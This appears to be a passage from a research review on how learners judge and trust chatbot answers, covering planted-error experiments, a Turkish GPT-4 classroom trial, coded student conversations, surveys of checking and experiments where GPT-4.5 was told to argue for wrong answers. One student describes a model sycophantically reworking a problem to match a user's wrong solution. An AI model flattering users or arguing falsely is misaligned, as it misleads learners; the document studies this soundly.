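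The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. With only about 63 learners per group, this result does not establish that half-wrong feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong. It could plausibly be worse, because learners who receive a mixture have to judge each message separately and tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones, whereas learners who conclude that all the feedback is unreliable can distrust every message, and that low trust is well calibrated.

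Ordinary chatbots are even less like the always-wrong condition, because they usually make few errors in school subjects, so the result provides little reassurance about the errors students are most likely to meet in their answers.

It is also unclear how useful learners found the faulty feedback. The extended abstract reports both that learners whose feedback was always wrong rated it more useful than the other two feedback groups did, and that perceived usefulness declined as errors increased.

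### Why the two experiments disagree

Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, connect the finding by Steinbach and colleagues with older research on erroneous worked examples, which are solved problems that contain a mistake for students to study. They cite a 2013 algebra study by Booth and others as evidence that working on and correcting wrong solutions can lead to deeper understanding than studying correct solutions alone.

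Students can correct a mistake only if they know or suspect it is there. A teacher who hands out a flawed solution as an exercise can tell the class that it is flawed. Learners whose mathematics feedback was always wrong seem to have realised on their own that it was wrong, while most participants in the statistics lesson did not notice the errors. Research on worked examples may therefore explain why the mathematics group learned, but it gives no reason to expect students to benefit from mistakes they overlook.

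Alternatively, the faulty mathematics feedback may have ended with correct answers. A learner who sees the right answer can try to work out how to reach it, even if the explanation is muddled. In their extended abstract, Steinbach and colleagues do not report whether the final answers were correct, how old the learners were, or which model they used.

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that people can learn from an explanation even when its final answer is wrong. Participants practised high school mathematics with different kinds of help and then answered similar new questions unaided. In the first experiment, the 1,200 participants learned more from a language model's explanations than from seeing only the correct answers. The benefit was largest for those who had tried the problems first. In the second experiment, some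 explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. Participants who saw these learned less than those who saw correct explanations, but more than those who saw only the correct answers.

The kind of error may explain this. An explanation with a multiplication slip can still show the right method, which is what a student needs for the next problem. Li and colleagues instead planted false statements about statistics itself. A student who applies a false rule will keep getting that type of problem wrong, however careful they are.

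The experiments also measured different things. The scores of 25–30% in the statistics lesson come from practice problems that learners worked on with the chatbot's help. Steinbach and Kumar and their colleagues tested learners after the help had ended. If learners copy a wrong answer and soon forget it, their practice scores will fall sharply but their later scores may hardly change. A trial in Turkey measured both practice and later scores.

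### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 at one large high school in Turkey. The trial took place in autumn 2023 and used GPT-4, now an old model, although the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

The researchers assigned each of about fifty classes to one of three groups, and each class had four 90-minute sessions. A teacher first reviewed a mathematics topic the students had already studied. The students then practised with their notes and textbook, and two of the groups also had a chatbot. Finally, all students took an exam without any help. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

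One chatbot, GPT Base, worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Its prompt contained the problem and instructions to tutor the student and follow the student's requests. The other, GPT Tutor, also had the correct solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but never the full solution. The notes for one problem about parallel lines included the mistake of giving the slope as 2 instead of 2/3.

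Adding the estimated effects to the average scores of the group without a chatbot gives the following results, out of 100:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on exam scores. Students who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam.

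An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports how often GPT Base was wrong. The researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time. In 42% of cases the reasoning was partly or completely wrong, and in 8% the steps were right but the arithmetic was not. These figures come from repeated tests, so the error rate in students' own conversations may have differed.

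Students carried the chatbot's errors into their practice work. The researchers' estimates imply that students with GPT Base scored about 36 points higher than those without a chatbot on problems it always got right, and about 9 points lower on problems where its reasoning was always wrong. Arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as faulty reasoning, although high school students should find them easier to spot. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were simply copying answers.

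Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so Bastani and colleagues could check whether GPT Base's errors on a practice problem lowered students' scores on the matching exam problem. They found no significant effect from faulty reasoning and only weak evidence that arithmetic errors lowered scores (p < 0.1). They therefore argue that GPT Base harmed learning mainly because students used it as a crutch.

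That is probably right, but the trial does not show that the errors did no lasting harm. For a problem on which GPT Base's reasoning was always wrong, the estimated effect on the matching exam problem is compatible with anything from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 5. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that an error-free GPT Base would still have caused about two thirds of the exam loss, though this figure is also uncertain.

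Current models would almost certainly solve more of these problems. If students used them in the same way, their practice scores would rise further, but much of the harm to learning could remain. Although fewer students would copy wrong answers, students might still be poorly prepared to recognise the ones that were left.

GPT Tutor's better results do not show how much accuracy matters, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base both in having the correct solutions and in withholding them from students. Even a model that has the solution can give faulty feedback. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 feedback messages from GPT-4 to 70 university students who took a mock statistics exam in Munich. About 7% contained errors, although the model had the lecturers' answers. The study defined errors broadly, to include anything likely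 to mislead or confuse a first-semester student.

### How much other trials can add

Few other studies can settle such questions. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched a Stanford collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 that met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, but only 32 met the standard. Schwartz (2026) reported on the review in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an article for the American newspaper *Education Week*.

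The 52 papers include the Turkish trial but not the experiments by Li, Steinbach or Kumar and their colleagues. Most of the reviewed papers come from a single preprint server, so the reviewers may have missed relevant work published elsewhere. The review is therefore more useful for judging how chatbots affect learning in general than how their errors affect it.

Newer trials in the review complicate the case for withholding answers. In a trial by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation from GPT-5 did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. In Germany, Fütterer and colleagues found that 241 students in grades 7 to 9 learned about as much with a standard chatbot as with versions that added prompts about motivation or learning strategies. Walker and colleagues suggest that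 the content of a tool's guidance may also matter. GPT Tutor withheld answers and also used teachers' notes, whereas the hints in the Cao trial came from the AI.

### Prior knowledge and a first attempt as protection

Li (2025), in *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, suggests that teachers could keep chatbots out of lessons that introduce a concept and bring them in later, when students know the basics. Li also recommends that developers and educators assess the likely effects of such systems before deploying them.

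The advice to wait is sensible but rests on indirect evidence. In the statistics lesson, errors lowered scores most among learners with little prior knowledge, but the experiment did not compare early and late use. In the mathematics experiment, prior knowledge helped learners recognise faulty feedback but did not significantly change how much they learned from it.

Trials of ordinary chatbot use have also had mixed results. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Lehmann and colleagues in which university students in Germany and the Netherlands learned to program in Python. Access to ChatGPT had no overall effect on learning but left students with little prior knowledge further behind. In a trial by Anand and Idan with 179 American undergraduates, most of them in engineering, ChatGPT improved learning about AI, and prior knowledge made no difference to the gains. Students who were better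 at writing prompts and at filtering and verifying the chatbot's output learned more.

Students who have been taught a topic may still not know it well enough to catch errors. The Turkish students had already studied each topic and had just watched a teacher solve examples on the board. Yet those without a chatbot scored only 28 out of 100 during practice, and many of those with GPT Base asked it for the answer. Students who copy an answer without reading it also don't use what they do know.

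Asking students to attempt a problem first might help, because they would then have their own answer to compare with the chatbot's. Kumar and colleagues found that explanations helped most when participants had tried the problem first. But in a trial by Singh and colleagues, 97 American graduate students practised writing hints to help others correct computer code. Those who received AI help only after submitting their own hints became better at identifying errors during practice, but did not learn significantly more than the other groups.

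Attempting a question before consulting an AI may also reduce trust in it. In another trial in the Stanford review, Islam and colleagues divided 42 American undergraduates into three groups: one answered questions before consulting an AI, one had to verify its output, and one used it without restrictions. Students who answered first rated the AI as less credible than those with unrestricted access, while the ratings of those who had to verify its output did not differ significantly from the unrestricted group's. These ratings concern the AI in general, so they do not show whether students became better at recognising its errors or only more suspicious of it.

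## What students do and say in ordinary use

Experimenters who plant errors know which answers are wrong, but they also decide how many errors students see. Records of real conversations contain the errors the chatbot makes in ordinary use, but researchers have to find them afterwards. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) identified the errors in 315 conversations between ChatGPT-4 and 182 students at Johns Hopkins University in the United States.

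### Quiz conversations coded in four steps

The students were taking introductory courses in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health, and they normally worked through problems with other students. In autumn 2023, they spent half an hour doing a short quiz with ChatGPT instead. Few knew the tool well. Another 34 students had access to it but never used it.

Zheng and colleagues asked four yes-or-no questions about each conversation. Was ChatGPT factually correct? Did it address what the student had asked? Did the student follow its advice? Was the student's final quiz answer right? Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no gives each conversation a four-digit code.

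One student asked ChatGPT for the formula that relates heat to entropy. It replied ΔS = Q/T, where Q is heat and T is temperature, which was correct (1) and relevant (1). The student used the formula (1) but submitted 100/20, which was wrong (0), so the conversation was coded 1-1-1-0. Another student got the same formula and submitted 100/293, which was right (1-1-1-1). The first student apparently entered the temperature in degrees Celsius instead of kelvins (20 °C is 293 K).

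The twelve possible patterns occurred this often:

| ChatGPT's answer | What the student did | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | Followed it | 65 | 66 |
| Right and relevant | Did not follow it | 35 | 46 |
| Right but off the question | Followed it | 1 | 1 |
| Right but off the question | Did not follow it | 6 | 39 |
| Wrong | Followed it | 17 | 13 |
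| Wrong | Did not follow it | 9 | 17 |

Students who followed correct, relevant advice still got the quiz question wrong half the time. Many of them, like the student with the entropy formula, had good reason to trust the answer but could not apply it. A correct answer could be irrelevant when, for example, a student asked whether "this" could be solved with a certain rule but forgot to include the problem.

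In Zheng and colleagues' study, students ignored good advice from ChatGPT and failed in 22% of the cases where they could have, about the same as the 23% for following wrong advice and failing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, pointing out that the first failure occurred in 46 conversations and the second in 13. But ChatGPT gave almost four times as many right, relevant answers as wrong ones, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice.

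The rate of over-reliance was much higher if it includes every wrong answer a student accepted, whatever happened next. Students followed 30 of the 56 wrong answers (54%) and 131 of the 212 right, relevant ones (62%). These shares give a d′ of about 0.2, so students barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But the sample of wrong answers is small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about −6 to +23 percentage points.

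The coding probably makes students look worse at judging ChatGPT's answers than they were. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, answered the first three of the four coding questions, and teaching assistants graded only the final answers. In a check of fewer than 30 conversations, GPT-4o's labels matched human ones more than 85% of the time. Most of ChatGPT's answers were right, so if GPT-4o marked one in ten of those as wrong, about half of the 56 answers labelled wrong were really right.

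The results suggest this may have happened. Students who followed advice that GPT-4o had labeled wrong reached the right answer in 17 of 30 cases, slightly more often than those who followed advice labeled right. GPT-4o also had instructions to label a whole conversation wrong if ChatGPT made a mistake anywhere in it, so some of these students may have followed the parts that were correct.

### French pupils and ChatGPT's science answers

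In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 six science problems each and let them ask ChatGPT 3.5 as many questions as they liked. The pupils then explained each solution in their own words.

Every problem came with a suggested prompt that the pupil could type into ChatGPT. Some suggestions were efficient, meaning they stated the goal and the context, and others were vague. Efficient suggestions produced a good explanation 84% of the time, compared with 31% for vague ones and 39% for prompts the pupils wrote themselves.

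Pupils could barely tell the efficient suggested prompts from the vague ones (an average d′ of 0.19, which could be due to chance). They also used about three quarters of the prompts they had judged to be poor. The prompts were on paper, so pupils had to type them in, but using one was still less work than thinking of another question.

The pupils rated each of ChatGPT's answers on a three-point scale. They gave one of the top two ratings to 76% of the answers that the researchers considered good and 71% of those considered poor. The average d′ was 0.07, again no better than chance. The researchers classed answers as poor if they were vague, circular or isolated from the problem, even if they were true. The study therefore measures how well pupils recognise shallow explanations. They might do better or worse at recognising false ones.

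The 71% also overstates how easily the poor answers satisfied students. The researchers counted the middle rating as acceptance, but that rating described an answer as general or incomplete, which is a fair judgment of a vague explanation.

Pupils sent ChatGPT 400 questions in total, and only 22 were follow-ups, from 14 pupils. The other 49 pupils asked one question per problem. The paper also reports that pupils followed up 31.8% of the answers they had rated as unsatisfactory. However, 31.8% is also the share of follow-ups that came after a vague suggested prompt (7 of 22), so the figure may not measure what the text describes.

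On average, pupils explained about half of the problems correctly. Those who received more good answers did best, and asking a follow-up after a poor answer also predicted success. Recognising poor answers made a smaller difference. The estimate for follow-ups is based on very few pupils, and those who asked may have been more motivated.

Pupils with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at judging both prompts and answers, much as the engineering students who used AI most were worst at judging its solutions. Pupils who felt more confident that they already knew the topic were also worse at judging answers. Abdelghani and colleagues measured this confidence but did not test what the pupils knew, so the finding does not contradict the evidence that knowledge protects students.

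Students can question a chatbot further and still end up with a wrong explanation. *Generative AI as a lab partner* (2024) describes 19 high school students who used ChatGPT during physics experiments. One group understood that it should ask ChatGPT several questions to see whether the answers made sense, but the conversation still led the group to a wrong explanation of what held up a styrofoam particle between loudspeakers.

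### How often users question an answer in the chat

Company records cover far more conversations but give less detail about each one. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a model to search 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026 for signs of skilled use. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% of the conversations and checked facts in 8.7%. The sample includes all kinds of users, so the rates for students may differ. It also excludes single exchanges, in which users have no chance to question an answer, so the rates across all conversations would be lower.

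Users checked facts less often when Claude had produced something like a document or a piece of code (5.5% of conversations, compared with 9.2% of the others). Users may be less likely to question work that looks finished. But Anthropic also points out that people can test a program by running it, which wouldn't show up in the conversation.

In *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025) found that vocational students in Singapore asked for verification in 1.5% of their queries to StudyBuddy. The students used this chatbot to prepare for exams, and researchers had designed it with the lecturers. The figure is lower than Anthropic's, but the two are not comparable because a query is a single message and Anthropic counts whole conversations. The students may also have trusted StudyBuddy more than an ordinary chatbot because it came from their lecturers.

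Students who rarely question a chatbot's answers are not always making a mistake. In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied a GPT-4 assistant that drew on course materials. In spring 2024, 589 users in three computer science courses at the Colorado School of Mines started about 12,000 conversations with it. About 31% of the conversations ended after one exchange, and students seldom discussed the answers they got.

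The researchers graded the assistant's answers in a sample of 600 conversations. They found that 92.3% were correct and helpful, 5.5% were unhelpful or beside the point, and 2.2% contained errors. A student who challenged every answer would have found a mistake about once in 46 attempts. In terms of accuracy, moving on after one reply was usually reasonable, although the student may have learned less than from a longer discussion.

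Liu and colleagues do not report whether students questioned the 13 erroneous answers more often than the others. Without that comparison, a low rate of questioning could reflect either good judgment or little caution.

### How students say they notice hallucinations

Students who never question an answer in the chat may still be judging it, and the simplest way to find out is to ask them. In autumn 2025, *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* used three open questions to ask 63 final-year computer engineering students for examples of hallucinations, how they identify them and why hallucinations occur.

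False or non-existent sources were the most common complaint, making up nearly a quarter of the 87 comments about specific problems. Invented facts came next. Students also described code that looked right but failed when they ran it, and a model that returned to its first suggestion after the others had failed. One student described sycophancy, saying that when given a wrong solution, the model reworked the problem to match because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong".

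Of the 96 usable comments on detection, slightly more than half described intuition, such as a feeling that the answer was illogical or strangely general. The other 46% described verification. Most of the verification comments described checking the answer outside the chatbot, by consulting lecture slides, textbooks or websites, or by running the code, but 30% of them described going back to the same model to repeat the question, ask for a source or ask how confident it was.

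If a student repeats a question and the chatbot's answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, but consistent answers may also be wrong, as some of GPT-5.1's were in mechanics. Asking for a source helps only if the student looks it up, because the model may have invented it.

The percentages are of comments, so they do not give the share of students who use each method. The questions also concern hallucinations that students noticed. A student who accepted twenty false answers and caught one can describe only the one she caught, and may reasonably think her method works.

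When students explained why models hallucinate, most mentioned how models generate text, which is broadly right. Others blamed a bug in the program or a badly written prompt. Many described the model as looking up answers in a database and making something up when it finds nothing. *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content*, a 2024 study, found the same idea among trainee physics teachers, who most often pictured ChatGPT as a database.

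The database picture is wrong but somewhat useful, because it leads students to expect errors on obscure topics, where chatbots do make more of them. However, it gives students no reason to expect a mistake in a calculation or on a standard topic, and it does not explain why a model would abandon a correct answer when a student objects. Students who hold this view may therefore be less careful with the textbook questions they ask most often.

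### Trust in AI and in people

Students sometimes use a chatbot they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students at the University of Illinois. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by an AI, and both sources included wrong explanations. At first the students did not know who had written which. Later they saw author labels, which were correct in one round and swapped in another.

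The students said they trusted teaching assistants and instructors more than AI, because these people knew the subject and understood where students struggle. But they often avoided asking them for help because they feared looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They doubted AI's accuracy but used it because it was private and always available. One student called it "terrible at math" but had no other option when stuck at two in the morning.

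Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance can be independent. But they mostly use "reliance" to mean turning to a source for help, which is different from accepting what it says. A student who distrusts a chatbot, asks it a question at night and then checks the reply may be well calibrated. Interviews with eight students can show that some distrust chatbots and still use them, but not how common this is.

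Figures on use are also a poor guide to trust, because students use chatbots partly for convenience. Gallup's figure from November 2026 shows that 68% of people aged 15 to 22 had asked AI for advice, but not how many believed the advice or acted on it.

Trust may still influence use by changing how helpful a chatbot seems. *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) found no significant direct link between students' trust in a chatbot and their intention to use it. But students who trusted it more also found it more useful and easier to use, and trust was linked to intention indirectly through these views. One plausible reason is that students who doubt every reply have to spend time checking, which makes the chatbot less convenient.

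The students in Illinois said citations would make them more willing to trust AI, but citations would improve their judgment only if they opened the sources.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) reports interviews with university students who used AI-generated study materials labeled as verified by an expert. Students were wary of such materials at first. One had found mistakes in ChatGPT's summaries, and another had a sister in computer science who kept saying that AI makes things up. The label reassured students because it referred to someone they knew. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA," meaning a graduate teaching assistant.

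An expert's check is a sensible basis for a novice's trust because she does not have to judge the content herself, but it depends on how carefully the expert has checked. A student with dyslexia said that he could now listen without stopping to wonder whether a term was real. That is a relief if the materials are correct, but it would make him less likely to notice a mistake. Another student said that the label made them more critical.

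### Why saying one checks is weak evidence of checking

Nearly all students say in surveys that they check chatbot answers. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) found that 91.6% of university students endorsed verifying answers. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) found that, for every assignment, at least 92% of the students who had used a language model reported some form of check. Yet users checked facts in fewer than one in ten of the conversations with Claude.

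These figures could all be accurate. Suppose that 100 students each have 20 conversations with a chatbot and each checks a fact in one of them. All 100 can truthfully say that they check, but only 5% of the conversations contain a check. A survey that counts students or assignments will nearly always give a higher figure than a record that counts conversations. Students' trust could be badly calibrated whether they check often or rarely, because calibration depends on which answers they check.

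The word "check" also covers very different actions. The computer science students could choose manual reasoning, testing or a web search, and about half reported using exactly two methods. Running a program can expose an error that its author did not suspect. Manual reasoning may mean working out the whole solution again or just reading it and deciding that it seems sensible. A novice who only reads it will miss most subtle errors.

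People may report less checking when asked about a specific piece of work. In Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026), an AI interviewer asked 129 people who had signed up for courses on using AI to describe a recent piece of work and how they had checked it. About half (51%) described comparing Claude's output with something outside the conversation, such as a document, a test or another person. Most were experienced users, and they were not necessarily students, so they probably check more than the average student.

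Lack of subject knowledge was the obstacle they mentioned most often, although the researchers had expected lack of time. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice on plants. Students new to a subject face the same obstacle whenever they ask about it.

Students know that their teachers want them to check chatbot answers, which probably inflates the reported rates of checking, but many still admit to not checking. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), 32.6% of students reported no verification on team assignments, and 61.4% reported none on the first team project. For individual work, the average was 12.2% and the baseline works out to 7.4%. Rates within the same course can therefore differ widely between team and individual work, perhaps because each team member assumes that someone else will check. A survey that asked only whether students verify AI output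 would miss this difference.

Even when students honestly report checking an answer, the check may not have worked. The students who endorsed verification so widely reported less progress in judging whether an output was accurate. The chemistry students in Michigan had to check every reference, but about half of their reports still contained fabricated ones. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a French trial of a lesson on AI, students' questionnaire answers did not predict their behavior.

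Zahra, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fluency Without Evidence* that researchers should give more weight to records of what students do. In two graduate courses with 20 participants, students' ratings of their own AI literacy rose over a semester, but their scores on a knowledge test in one of the courses did not. The researchers suggest that students may have gained confidence but not ability. The evidence for this is thin, because the test had only three questions and students' ratings of their own critical thinking did not rise either.

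Chat records are also incomplete. Students in these courses had to submit their conversations with the chatbot. Of 104 submissions, nine had no retrievable content, mostly because the students had sent private links, and another 20 did not show who had written what. Chat logs also leave out any checking that students do in a textbook, so they understate checking, while surveys probably overstate it. Researchers could measure checking more accurately by recording the whole screen while students work and having an expert grade each answer. This would show how often students check and whether they check the answers that are wrong.

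## Whether experience teaches users how far to trust

Over a school year, a student may read hundreds of chatbot answers, far more than a researcher could show her in an experiment. She might learn from them how far to trust the chatbot, provided she finds out which answers were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this feedback affects trust.

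### Five conversations with an assistant

Participants in four experiments first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. In the first two experiments, participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again.

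In the first three experiments, the researchers used GPT-4.5 as the adviser and told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

In Experiment 1, 123 participants got feedback after each conversation, in the form of the right answer. Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 other participants but gave no feedback. Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 people to get feedback or not, and replaced the conversation with a one-line hint for some of them. All three used undergraduates at one American university, aged about 21 on average. Experiment 4 recruited American adults online, aged about 37 on average, and gave them all feedback. Of these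 adults, 263 received advice, either from GPT-5 or from another participant.

The table gives the share who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth round.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser right in all four earlier rounds | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
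| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another person | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Participants who received feedback relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The gap between 38% and 48% in experiment 3 could easily be due to chance. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of the assistant's record, but an effect as large as the one with feedback is very unlikely.

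Participants switched less often in experiment 3 because the last question was one they had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. In experiments 1 and 2, they were unsure of the last question. That uncertainty also makes the 61% switching rate in experiment 1 less alarming, since Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

The one-line hint, which named an answer without giving reasons, persuaded far fewer people than a conversation did, but feedback changed its influence in a similar way. Participants therefore seem to have learned mainly how often the source was right, and the assistant's arguments added to its influence regardless of its past accuracy.

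A good record hardly helped human advisers, possibly because they explained even correct answers badly. When arguing for a right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

### Learning about the source and judging the answer

Feedback did not make participants better at judging whether a particular answer was right. In the last round of experiment 1, they switched to the assistant's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants had instead learned how readily to accept this assistant's answers in general, a change in threshold. That is enough when a source is always right or always wrong, but the chatbots students use for homework are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

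When users learn that an assistant has been right, its later errors can do more harm. In experiment 3 the assistant's last answer was always wrong. Among participants who had received feedback on its four right answers, 67% gave up their own correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had seen the same answers without feedback. This difference suggests that users can gain trust, at least when they begin with firm answers of their own, whereas Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained.

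Knowledge gave participants some protection against the assistant's wrong answers. In a pooled analysis of the experiments, people who were 50% confident in their own answer were about as easy to persuade of a wrong answer as of a right one. At 90% confidence, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so confidence is a poor guide to when someone can safely disagree with the assistant.

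Some participants resisted the assistant's errors without concluding that it was unreliable. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, when participants without feedback initially disagreed with the assistant, they adopted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. Yet by the fifth conversation, the group that had heard only wrong answers was no more sceptical than the other group. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of their own answer to keep it but still need outside confirmation before they blame the adviser.

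All the participants were adults with no financial reason to be accurate, and the assistant was trying to mislead some of them, whereas an ordinary chatbot errs by accident. These differences affect the persuasion rates more than the point about feedback, since accidental errors are no easier to learn from when nobody points them out.

Students doing homework seldom get feedback of this kind. Teachers may return work days later with one mark for the whole piece, when a student may no longer remember which steps came from the chatbot. A low mark may also reflect changes the student made to the chatbot's answer. Most private study gets no mark at all. Quick marking can change what students do. In one trial of a lesson with practice, pupils changed tools after a marked exercise.

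### How long it takes to learn a 5% error rate

Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of a student's questions wrong. Each week she asks it 20 questions, and her marked work later shows whether two of those answers were right. On average, she will learn of one error every ten weeks. She has a 36% chance of learning of none in the first ten weeks, and would need 59 marked answers, or about 30 weeks, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

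A student cannot work out a chatbot's error rate from one error. If 3 of her first 60 marked answers are wrong, the observed rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Narrowing it to two percentage points either side would require roughly 450 marked answers, which would take her more than four years to collect even without holidays. The company would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Her estimate would also be an average across all her questions, and the error rate may be far higher for references than for school science.

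If she noticed 15% of the errors in her unmarked answers, like the learners in the statistics lesson with planted errors, she would spot about one error in every 133 answers. She would take the errors she missed for right answers, so her own experience would misleadingly suggest an error rate below 1%.

The always-wrong assistant was much easier to learn about because all four marked answers were wrong. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, four marked answers are all correct about 81% of the time. Most users would then see the same perfect record as the group in experiment 3 that later followed a wrong answer two times out of three.

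### Users' confidence in their own performance

People working with a chatbot also have to judge how well they are doing. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 American adults, with an average age of about 40, to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Participants had to consult GPT-4o at least once on every problem and received no marks along the way.

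On average, participants predicted they would get 16.0 problems right and afterwards believed they had got 16.5. They actually got 13.0, so doing the problems did not bring their estimates closer to the truth. They also expected the chatbot, GPT-4o, to solve 16.5 problems on its own and raised that estimate to 17.7 afterwards, although it averaged 13.7. Much of their overconfidence in themselves may therefore have been misplaced trust in the chatbot.

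Confidence in individual answers only slightly indicated whether they were right, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, although the correlation was weak (0.21). A questionnaire about AI literacy may partly measure confidence, so the correlation does not show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident.

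A separate sample of 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI also overestimated their scores, which averaged 9.5. In the model that Fernandes and colleagues fitted, the bias was about twice as large among people using AI, but the two groups came from different studies. In a later experiment, the team offered participants extra pay for judging their performance accurately, and most still prompted ChatGPT only once per question, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Aalto University's 2025 announcement of the published paper.

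Having an AI answer available can also stop people from admitting that they do not know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 adults recruited online. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*, and participants could decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

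In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 6%. Three larger experiments also varied payment, but only the first of these measured confidence. Without payment, access to AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. When participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with access asked the AI slightly less often and got 17% right, but their average confidence was still 74.

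Answering more questions would be sensible with a chatbot that is usually right, and the newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were often right on most of these questions. But the rise in confidence still matters for learning from experience, because a student who feels sure of an answer has much less reason than one who knows she doesn't know it to open a textbook, where she might discover the chatbot's mistake.

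Using AI does not always lead people to overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants practised with or without AI and predicted their scores on a six-item final test. Those who had practised with ordinary AI help underestimated their scores by 0.5 points on average, and those without AI by 0.9. The groups did not differ significantly. These results may differ from those of Fernandes and colleagues because predicting a later test score is a different judgment from estimating how many answers one has just got right with a chatbot's help.

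### When people abandon a system that errs

Older research found that people could be too quick to stop relying on a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to use details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants also saw a statistical model's forecasts, and feedback followed every forecast. Participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

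In the first experiment, the model's practice forecasts missed by 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for participants who made their own forecasts alongside it. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Their average confidence in it was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves.

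Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform. The participants were adults, and the samples' mean ages ranged from the early twenties to the mid-thirties.

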